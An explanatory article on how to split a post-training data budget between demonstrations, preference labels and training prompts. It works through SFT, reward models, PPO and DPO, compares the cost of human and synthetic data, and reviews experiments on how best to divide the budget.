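# How to divide a human feedback budget between demonstrations, preference labels and training prompts

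## The three kinds of human data and what each one teaches

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but often fails to do what a user asks. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people write good answers for the model to imitate, judge the answers it produces, and supply the prompts it answers during training.

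A demonstration is a prompt together with a good answer that an annotator has written or approved. A preference label is an annotator's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A training prompt is a request with no answer or judgement attached. All three draw on the same money and the same annotators' hours, so whoever pays has to decide how much of each to buy, which depends on how each one affects the model.

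*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a typical three-stage pipeline and traces it to InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents that project. The example below illustrates the stages with one of the paper's sample prompts, which asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. The answers and scores in the example are invented.

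### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

An annotator reads the bear prompt and writes the story that a good assistant ought to have written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce it. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, in the usual way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

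Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model seen as a rule for choosing answers, and $\theta$ is its adjustable weights. So $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, given the bear prompt, writes exactly the annotator's story, and lowering the loss means raising that probability.

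A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole story is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training therefore raises the probability of every word the annotator used, including the many that have nothing to do with why the story is good. A model's outputs can also improve while it gets worse at predicting held-out demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit on held-out loss after one pass through the demonstrations, but they trained for sixteen passes because people preferred the results.

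### Preference labels and the reward model

After SFT the model can write its own bear stories, and each attempt is different because the model samples its words at random. The annotator reads several attempts and ranks them. At OpenAI the annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four stories yield six preference labels and nine yield thirty-six.

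To turn the labels into something a machine can optimise, developers assume that every answer has a hidden quality score, its reward, and that the better answer usually wins. The Bradley-Terry model makes "usually" exact:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, annotators prefer each one half the time. They prefer an answer 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 88% of the time if it is two points higher.

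The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every bear story would not change any predicted judgement, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only relative rewards. A set of labels can show that story A is better than story B without showing whether either is good.

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference labels to give any answer a score. They typically take a language model, remove its final layer and attach one that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for a reward model $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$:

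$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser of each comparison in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the reward model scores winners further above losers.

The number of pairs in a dataset overstates how much information it contains. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the pairs from one prompt share the same few answers. Keeping each prompt's pairs together as one unit of training fixed this. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are still useful, but they contain much less information than thirty-six pairs from thirty-six prompts. The labels are also noisy, and OpenAI's trained annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry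 model treats such disagreement as random error around one shared reward, which is convenient but wrong when people want different things.

### Prompts and policy optimisation

In the last stage the bear prompt arrives with nothing attached. The policy writes a fresh story, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring stories become more likely. This is policy optimisation. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. The goal has two parts:

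$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own answers, where $\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of prompts alone. The right-hand term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers the policy now writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

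In practice, the algorithm subtracts the penalty from each answer's score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy writes a bear story that scores 2.0 but is now about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. The log of that ratio is 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the story nets 1.5. A plainer story that scores 1.6 with a log ratio of 1 also nets 1.5, so both stories earn the same reward in training.

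Developers keep the policy close to the SFT model because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the SFT model's. Its scores become unreliable on very different answers, so a policy can raise its score while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls, a failure called overoptimisation. For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests.

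The stages can be repeated. InstructGPT collected most of its comparisons on answers from SFT models and some on answers from policies already trained with PPO. The bear prompt passes through all three stages here, but a prompt doesn't have to.

### What each kind of data can and cannot teach

A demonstration can teach the model an answer it would hardly ever have produced on its own, but it doesn't show which features of that answer matter. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a request to explain gradient descent in two sentences. A demonstration can supply a correct short answer, and comparing that answer with a correct page-long derivation also shows the model that the short one is better for this prompt. Tone, caution and when to refuse are similar cases, since many answers would be acceptable and no single one defines the standard. Good demonstrations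 are also slow and expensive to write, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because in the standard pipeline they only rank answers that the model can already produce. If all four bear stories are dull, labelers can only pick the least dull one, and the model isn't shown a better story. This is the main reason that demonstrations come before preference training. How informative a label is also depends on the pair being compared. Raschka notes that when the preferred answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the rejected one, the model can't learn from the label which difference decided the choice. He adds that the rejected answer should be plausible, because a comparison with an obviously bad answer is easy to label but teaches a competent model little.

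*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, complicates this last piece of advice. It describes a model that had learned about as much as it could from imitation, since further SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. The developers then paired such answers with ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the stronger answers. No person judged the pairs; the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. At the 32-billion-parameter size, this stage raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on a programming test from 75.8 to 81.9, but lowered the score on a test of following exact instructions from 83.9 to 80.6. So pairs with a large gap in quality can teach a model a good deal, at least when the aim is reasoning skill. Raschka's advice seems safer for style and judgement, where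 the difference between better and worse answers is finer. The experiment also shows that preference pairs need not come from the model in training, although in human labelling they usually do.

A bare prompt contains no human judgement. It determines which requests the policy trains on, and therefore where the reward model's scores matter. Prompts from real users are valuable because they train the policy on the kinds of requests the finished model will receive. But they cannot correct the reward model. If it overrates sentimental endings, adding more requests for bear stories will train the policy to write sentimental endings.

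### Direct preference optimisation

The three-stage pipeline is cumbersome because it requires training several models and generating fresh answers throughout the last stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, avoids much of this work by training the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. This merges reward modelling and policy optimisation into one stage, with SFT still a separate stage before it.

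The derivation starts from the objective with the KL penalty, which has a known best solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference policy's probabilities and scales up the answers with high rewards. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

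$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model. Let $h_\theta(y)$ stand for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the trained policy is likelier than the reference to write answer $y$ and negative when it is less likely. Training minimises the average loss over all the comparisons, and for a single comparison the loss is:

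$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both $h_\theta$ terms are 0 and the model in effect gives the two responses in each pair even odds of being preferred. Training then raises the probability of the winning bear story relative to the losing one. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

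The budget therefore no longer needs to cover a separate stock of training prompts and has to be divided only between demonstrations and preference labels. Preference pairs can also supply the demonstrations. Banerjee and colleagues buy no demonstrations in their experiments. They use the winning answer of each preference pair as the target for SFT, then use the whole pair for DPO. Those demonstrations, however, are only as good as the better of two candidates.

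### How InstructGPT divided its data

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 12,725 prompts for SFT, 33,207 for the reward model and 31,144 for PPO. SFT therefore had about 17% of the training prompts, the reward model 43% and PPO 40%.

These percentages are a poor guide to where the human work went. The 31,144 PPO prompts all came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model, and nobody labelled them. Annotators ranked four to nine answers for each of the 33,207 reward-model prompts, which produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. They also wrote the prompts for 11,295 of the demonstrations, because customers were not yet sending GPT-3 many plain instructions. The team often made several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples inside it, so there were fewer separate demonstrations than the total suggests. Most were also very short,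 with a median answer of 18 tokens on annotators' own prompts and 39 on customers' prompts.

A team of about 40 contractors produced all the labels. Human evaluators preferred the SFT models to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the PPO models to the SFT models. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results are good evidence for using all the stages, but they don't show whether 13:33:31 was the right ratio. Much of the split reflects which prompts OpenAI had available.

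### A pipeline from 2026

Recent open pipelines look very different. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an assistant from the open base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base, with one SFT stage followed by seven stages of policy optimisation. The SFT stage used 9,014,929 examples. The later stages used 121,161 prompts for reasoning, 29,405 for programming, about 27,000 for following instructions, roughly 8,000 tasks for agents that use tools, and finally 75,815 prompts for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

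| Pipeline | SFT examples | Preference data | Prompts for policy optimisation | Who supplied the answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725 | 33,207 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked answers each | 31,144 | About 40 contractors |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, *Olmo 3* | 2,253,916 | 200,000 pairs (DPO) | 104,869 | Models and automatic checks |
| Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues | 9,014,929 | None used directly | About 260,000 | Mostly models and automatic checks |

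The Amazon team commissioned no new human annotation. Its SFT examples came from 17 public datasets, to which people mostly contributed the questions, such as olympiad problems, GitHub issues and conversations with chatbots. Other models wrote many of the answers, but the published list of sources is not detailed enough to calculate the exact human share. The examples average about 3,000 tokens of text to imitate, compared with a few dozen in 2022, which partly explains why contractors no longer write them.

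The final stage is the most informative for anyone who buys preference labels. Its 75,815 prompts come from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic built. Chang and colleagues kept the prompts but did not train on the human labels. Instead, an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the policy's new answers, so any human judgement entered this stage only indirectly, through the data behind that reward model. The team chose this method over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers rather than a fixed set of old ones. The stage raised the win rate on a creative writing test, judged by another language model, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

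## Pricing the data and stating the problem

The counts in these pipelines show how much data each team used but not how much it spent, because a written answer, a judgement and a bare prompt cost very different amounts. To divide a budget, a developer needs those prices and some estimate of how much each kind of data improves the model.

### The rule for dividing a budget

Suppose a team buys $n_D$ demonstrations at a price of $c_D$ each, $n_P$ preference labels at $c_P$ and $n_X$ training prompts at $c_X$. Let $F(n_D,n_P,n_X)$ be the performance of the finished model on whatever measure the team cares about, such as how often people prefer its answers to a rival's. With a budget of $B$, the problem is:

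$$\max\; F(n_D,n_P,n_X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_D n_D + c_P n_P + c_X n_X \le B$$

One more demonstration raises performance by about $\partial F/\partial n_D$, so one more dollar of demonstrations raises it by that amount divided by $c_D$. If a dollar of demonstrations would help more than a dollar of labels, the team can improve the model for free by moving a dollar from labels to demonstrations. It should keep moving money until no such trade remains, which happens when:

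$$\frac{1}{c_D}\frac{\partial F}{\partial n_D} = \frac{1}{c_P}\frac{\partial F}{\partial n_P} = \frac{1}{c_X}\frac{\partial F}{\partial n_X}$$

The last dollar spent on each kind of data should yield the same gain. If the first dollar spent on one kind would yield less than the last dollar spent on the others, the team should buy none of that kind. With DPO, there is no prompt term, so the team divides the budget only between demonstrations and preference labels.

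The rule depends on how much the last dollar spent on each kind of data improves the model, not on the average improvement per dollar. Even if demonstrations accounted for most of the change from base model to assistant, the next dollar may be better spent on preference labels or training prompts.

### A worked example

Using the rule requires a formula for how error falls as data grows. A common choice is a power law for each stage. Leaving prompts aside:

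$$L = L_0 + A\,n_D^{-a} + C\,n_P^{-g}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, so lower is better, and $L_0$ is the part that no amount of this data removes. The term $A\,n_D^{-a}$ is the error that more demonstrations could still remove, and $C\,n_P^{-g}$ is the error that more labels could still remove. The exponents $a$ and $g$ determine how quickly each error falls as data is added. Halving an error takes four times as much data if its exponent is 0.5 and sixteen times as much if it is 0.25.

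The last dollar of demonstrations removes $aA\,n_D^{-a-1}/c_D$ of error, and the last dollar of labels removes $gC\,n_P^{-g-1}/c_P$. Setting these equal and rearranging gives:

$$\frac{c_D n_D}{c_P n_P} = \frac{a A\,n_D^{-a}}{g C\,n_P^{-g}}$$

The left side is the ratio of spending on demonstrations to spending on labels. The right side is the ratio of the remaining errors, each multiplied by its exponent. The split therefore depends on how much error more data can still remove at each stage, and a stage with a large error that barely responds to more data receives less money than the size of its error suggests.

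Now for some invented numbers. A demonstration costs $4 and a label costs $1. The demonstration error is 40 divided by the square root of the number of demonstrations, and the label error is 20 divided by the fourth root of the number of labels. The best purchases at three budgets are:

| Budget | Demonstrations | Labels | SFT share, in money | Demonstration error left | Label error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
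| $192 | 32 | 64 | 67% | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| $8,192 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 50% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| $393,216 | 32,768 | 262,144 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

At $8,192 the label error is twice the demonstration error but shrinks with half the exponent, so the two kinds of data get equal money. The SFT share falls as the budget grows because the removable error from demonstrations shrinks faster. Even with fixed prices, the best split changes with the budget, so it can't be copied from a project with a different budget.

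In this example, moderate departures from the best split add little error. With a budget of $8,192, the best split leaves 3.75 points of removable error. Spending 25% of the money on SFT leaves 4.03 points and spending 75% leaves 3.99, but spending 90% leaves 4.67.

If the price of a demonstration doubles to $8, the best purchase at the same budget falls from 1,024 demonstrations to about 577, but their share of the money rises from 50% to 56%. Under this formula, a team should respond to a higher price by buying fewer demonstrations, but should not cut their share of the budget.

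### When one stage depends on another

In the additive formula, an extra label removes the same amount of error whether the team has bought ten demonstrations or ten thousand, which is a serious flaw.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) provides a counterexample, in which the base model Llama 3.1 8B was trained on school mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations and graded the model-written answers that made up the preference pairs. Using the whole budget of 10,000 examples for preference pairs and running DPO directly on the base model achieved little. Moving a tenth of the examples or less into demonstrations raised performance on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%.

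In one of their test questions, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels combined, and the heels are priced at $33 and $66. The correct price for the boots is $104. The base model answered $200 and showed no working. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it wrote numbered steps that repeated the same sum and never reached an answer. After 1,000 demonstrations and no preference pairs, its steps were clear, but it subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them and got $94. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs, it got $104.

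This is a single hand-picked question, but it illustrates Raghavendra and colleagues' explanation. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, and DPO penalises large departures from the reference model. A few demonstrations made step-by-step answers normal for the reference model, and the preference pairs could then improve them. DPO on the base model did slightly better at mathematics when the team weakened the penalty, which is consistent with this explanation.

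A formula that allows for this dependence has to let demonstrations change what labels are worth. One simple version is:

$$\text{gain} = f(n_D) + s(n_D)\,h(n_P)$$

Here $f$ is the gain from demonstrations alone, $h$ is the gain the labels would add to a well-prepared model, and $s$ rises from 0 towards 1 as demonstrations accumulate. The value of one more demonstration is now $f'(n_D) + s'(n_D)\,h(n_P)$. The additive formula leaves out the second term, which is how much that demonstration increases the gain from the labels.

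Suppose that 9,000 labels could add 15 points to a well-prepared model and that $s(n_D) = n_D/(n_D+100)$. The labels add nothing with no demonstrations, 7.5 points with 100, and 13.6 points with 1,000. The first 100 demonstrations therefore increase the gain from the labels by more than the next 900 do.

The equal-gain rule still holds after this change, but a team can no longer measure each stage alone and add the results. It has to vary the amounts of both kinds of data in the same experiment. Policy optimisation also depends on earlier stages. Its prompts are worth little if the reward model is poor, and with overoptimisation, spending an extra dollar on this stage can even make the model worse.

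### What the data costs

Researchers usually quote prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference label. Raghavendra and colleagues use these prices, but both are less reliable than they appear.

The demonstration price comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for building harder language tests. It reports that collecting and checking one example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI, three datasets that test whether one short piece of text follows from another. Writing such an example is much less work than writing a good answer to a user's request, so the demonstration price is probably far too low for most demonstrations developers would want today.

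The label price is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). It multiplies the 304 words an annotator would read, in a document and two summaries, by Google Cloud's list price of about $0.11 per 50 words. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a label, but the prices they quote give a range of 0.75 to 1.5 times.

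Judging by other figures, $0.67 is probably at least the right order of magnitude for crowd work. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 per pair, a little under a dollar, with three annotators judging each pair. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, which they get by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. But that project paid people to provoke harmful answers from a model, so this is also a borrowed price. Simpler judgements cost much less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about $0.08 each, and GPT-5.2 did it for about $0.001.

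For synthetic data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label at GPT-4o's February 2025 prices. Banerjee and colleagues paid more, $0.0102 per preference pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, mainly because their judge model voted 32 times on every pair. Their helpfulness data cost $1,068, of which $1,053 went on judging and under $16 on writing all the conversations. So the usual assumption that demonstrations cost more than labels can be badly wrong for synthetic data, where the price of a label depends on how many votes the buyer wants.

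Labelling with a model is not always much cheaper than paying crowdworkers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that labelling one example costs $0.0025 or less with a self-hosted model, about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and £0.41 (roughly $0.55) in total with three crowdworkers.

Experts are in a different price range. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models, advertises an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. In January, when the advertised average was $86, Fortune (2026) found postings on Mercor's site ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. These are the company's own figures, and a client presumably pays a margin on top of them.

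To convert an hourly rate into a price per item, we need to know how long each task takes. *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional work, found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reanalyses that test, puts the time an expert needs to do the work at 404 minutes. At $90 an hour, doing the work would cost about $606 and reviewing it about $164, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. If a preference label required two full reviews, one for each answer, the ratio of the cost of doing the work to the cost of the label would be about 1.9 to 1. Most prompts need far less work than these tasks, and an answer that takes an expert ten minutes would cost $15.

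| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50 to $1.00 | Short inference examples, *Dynabench* |
| Human preference label | $0.67 | Estimate from a price list, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| Human preference label | $1.30 | Earlier crowdworker bill, Banerjee and colleagues |
| Synthetic demonstration | $0.0023 | GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Synthetic preference label | $0.0011 | GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues |
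| Synthetic preference pair, 32 votes | $0.0102 to $0.0194 | Open models, Banerjee and colleagues |
| Expert demonstration, 404 minutes | About $606 | Rate from Mercor, time from *Counting the Bandages* |
| Expert review, 109 minutes | About $164 | Rate from Mercor, time from *GDPval* |

A team setting a real budget should replace these numbers with quotes for its own task and calculate the price per usable item. If three annotators judge each pair at $0.67 per judgment and the team then discards a tenth of the pairs, a usable label costs $2.23. The team should subtract fixed costs, such as recruiting annotators and writing guidelines, from the budget first instead of including them in the price per item. This may show that a small purchase of some kind of data isn't worth setting up.

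### Shares of money and shares of examples

"A 25% SFT share" can mean a quarter of the money or a quarter of the examples, and the two are the same only when a demonstration and a label cost the same. Let $\rho = c_D/c_P$ be the price of a demonstration relative to a label. If demonstrations take a share $s$ of the money, their share $q$ of the examples is given by the left-hand formula, and the right-hand one converts back:

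$$q = \frac{s}{s+\rho(1-s)} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{\rho q}{\rho q + 1 - q}$$

| Price of a demonstration relative to a label | 25% of the money buys this share of the examples | 25% of the examples takes this share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 31% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |
| 3.7 | 8% | 55% |
| 10 | 3% | 77% |

With a budget of $10,000, demonstrations at $10 each and labels at $1 each, spending a quarter of the money on demonstrations buys 250 of them and leaves enough for 7,500 labels. Making demonstrations a quarter of the examples instead means buying about 769 demonstrations and 2,308 labels. A reader who applies a paper's "25%" to the wrong quantity will therefore buy about three times as many demonstrations as intended, or about a third as many.

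The distinction also affects how to read experiments. Raghavendra and colleagues count their main budgets in examples, as do Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*. At the prices above, 10,000 examples cost $32,500 if a quarter are demonstrations and $77,500 if three quarters are, so comparing those splits at equal numbers of examples means comparing one dataset with another that costs more than twice as much. Both teams also ran versions with unequal prices.

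The same arithmetic applies to any two kinds of data. Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human preference label at about 130 times that of a synthetic one. If a team spends 90% of its money on human labels and 10% on synthetic ones, it gets about 14 synthetic labels for every human label. With a 99-to-1 split, it gets about 1.3.

### When computing costs matter

The costs so far cover only data, which is a safe simplification for small models and human annotators. Wang and colleagues found that the computing needed to train on one example costs between $0.00002, for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model, and $0.0003, for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00, which is three to five orders of magnitude more. The simplification is safe even if the annotation prices are off by a factor of ten.

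Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training costs far less than human labels, but they make an arithmetic error. They estimate GPU time at $1.75 an hour, based on rental companies' prices for the type of GPU they used. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour, so each example cost about $0.000175, not the $0.00001 they report. That is still thousands of times less than the cost of a human label.

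Both estimates come from small models trained on fixed examples with short answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The gap narrows or disappears under other conditions.

When labels are cheap, the cost of DPO belongs in the budget. A synthetic label costs $0.0011, and the $0.0003 for DPO is more than a quarter of that.

Compute costs matter more in policy optimisation, because the model has to generate many long answers for every prompt. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent for 100 steps of 16 prompts, with eight attempts at each prompt. This took about 1,536 GPU-hours, or nearly one GPU-hour per prompt. Even at $1.75 an hour, that is $1.68 per prompt, more than a crowd label costs. Efficiency varies a lot between systems. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a total training cost of about $1,700 for a research agent trained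 on 9,000 examples, or $0.19 each, and puts the cost of a comparable agent, DR Tulu, at more than $30,000.

Whether computing or annotation costs more then depends on who does the annotating. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang examine two models trained with reinforcement learning. Training MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing for roughly 140,000 samples, or $3.57 each, and training SkyRL-SQL took $360 for 600 samples, or $0.60 each. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made sample costs $100, which makes the data 28 times as expensive as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as expensive for SkyRL-SQL. At $0.67 per sample, however, the computing would cost five times as much as the data for MiniMax-M1 and about the same for SkyRL-SQL.

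The $100 is a guess, but a reasonable one for expert work, since it buys a little over an hour at Mercor's average rate. Their broader claim, that the industry spent 3.1 times as much on labelling as on computing in 2024, is weaker. It compares the revenue of whole labelling companies with the cost of final training runs for a handful of models, and leaves out the computing used for experiments.

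When compute does matter, the constraint keeps its form, but $c_D$, $c_P$ and $c_X$ each include the cost of training on one item as well as buying it. This can reverse the order of the prices. Wang and colleagues note that DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time per example as SFT, so for a team with free data and scarce GPUs, a demonstration costs about half as much as a preference label. Including compute matters most for training prompts, which may cost almost nothing to collect but a good deal to train on. Evaluation and the trial runs needed to find a good split are additional costs.

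## Dividing money between demonstrations and preference labels

Because small models take little compute to train, researchers can train the same one on many splits and compare the results. Raghavendra and colleagues did this in more than 1,000 training runs. They trained base models on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each budget, and preference pairs made up the rest. These percentages are shares of the number of examples, not of the money spent.

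### The four tasks

The main runs used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and others used smaller models from the same families, down to 1 billion parameters. Most runs used DPO for the preference stage. The team repeated some of them with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and saw similar patterns.

Each model was trained and tested on a single task. People supplied the judgements for two of the tasks, and models supplied the data for the other two.

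| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries by Reddit users | People's comparisons of two summaries | GPT-4o compares the model's summary with a reference |
| Helpfulness | The answers that people rated highest | Highest-rated against lowest-rated answer | GPT-4o compares the model's answer with a reference |
| Following exact instructions | Synthetic | Synthetic | Automatic checks (IFEval) |
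| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was right | A small model's solutions, scored from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o | Correct answers on GSM8K |

The team never paired human data in one stage with synthetic data in the other, because a difference in data quality could be mistaken for a difference between SFT and DPO. It also used separate prompts for the two stages, because reusing them had given worse results in early trials. Taking demonstrations from the preferred responses in preference pairs, as Banerjee and colleagues do, might save money but may worsen results for the same reason.

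### Which splits won

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, spending everything on demonstrations worked best. Larger budgets did best with a larger share of preference pairs, and Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three pairs for every demonstration. Spending nothing on demonstrations was a poor choice even at large budgets.

A bad split could waste much of the budget. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. The small dataset contained 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs, and the large one contained 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. The extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs therefore brought almost no improvement. Either the demonstrations had stopped helping long before, or training on so many of them left the model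 harder to improve with DPO.

The mathematics result calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues, who used the same data sources, count only about 7,500 demonstrations in GSM8K. A set of 15,000 would therefore have to include several solutions to the same question. Preference pairs also added least in mathematics, where even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

The threshold of 1,000 examples is rough. Wang and colleagues found that results below 5,000 examples were noisy and sometimes got worse as data was added, so they left those budgets out of their main analysis. The training recipe may also have favoured SFT at small budgets. Raghavendra and colleagues made two passes through the data in batches of 16 at every budget, so 100 preference pairs gave the model only about 13 updates. The learning rate for those updates was a tenth of the rate used for SFT. More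 passes through the same pairs might have improved the results.

Few teams that hire crowd workers will have a budget below 1,000 examples, but such small budgets are a bigger concern for expert work. At $15 for an answer that takes an expert ten minutes, 1,000 demonstrations cost $15,000, and for tasks that take a day or more they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A team that can't afford 1,000 examples should probably start with demonstrations alone.

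### The cold-start problem

Raghavendra and colleagues use the term "cold-start problem" for the difficulty of starting preference training from a base model with no SFT. DPO on the base models with 1 and 3 billion parameters brought little or no improvement on any task. With enough preference pairs, it improved summaries and instruction following in the 8-billion-parameter model, but it improved mathematics only modestly. SFT on the same base models produced steady gains as the amount of data grew, at every model size.

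To find out how many demonstrations would fix the problem, the team held the budget at 10,000 examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000, 100 and no SFT demonstrations (10%, 1% and 0% of the budget). They tested mathematics and instruction following, using both DPO and KTO. A small number of demonstrations improved mathematics substantially and instruction following by a smaller amount.

The difference between the tasks suggests that the base model had more trouble knowing how to answer than knowing the mathematics. The team checked this by reading 50 of each model's answers to GSM8K questions. They recorded whether each answer had the correct result, whether it showed any working in steps, and whether it followed the exact format the prompt asked for. They did not check whether the steps were right.

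The boots question was typical. The base model often gave a bare answer, even though its instructions asked for numbered steps. Training on preference pairs alone made it show its working more often but barely improved its accuracy, and replacing 1,000 of the pairs with demonstrations fixed most of this. The answer lengths fit this account. The base model's answers averaged 289 characters and the training solutions 457. After DPO alone the average rose to 568, and much of the text was rambling. After SFT and DPO it was 446.

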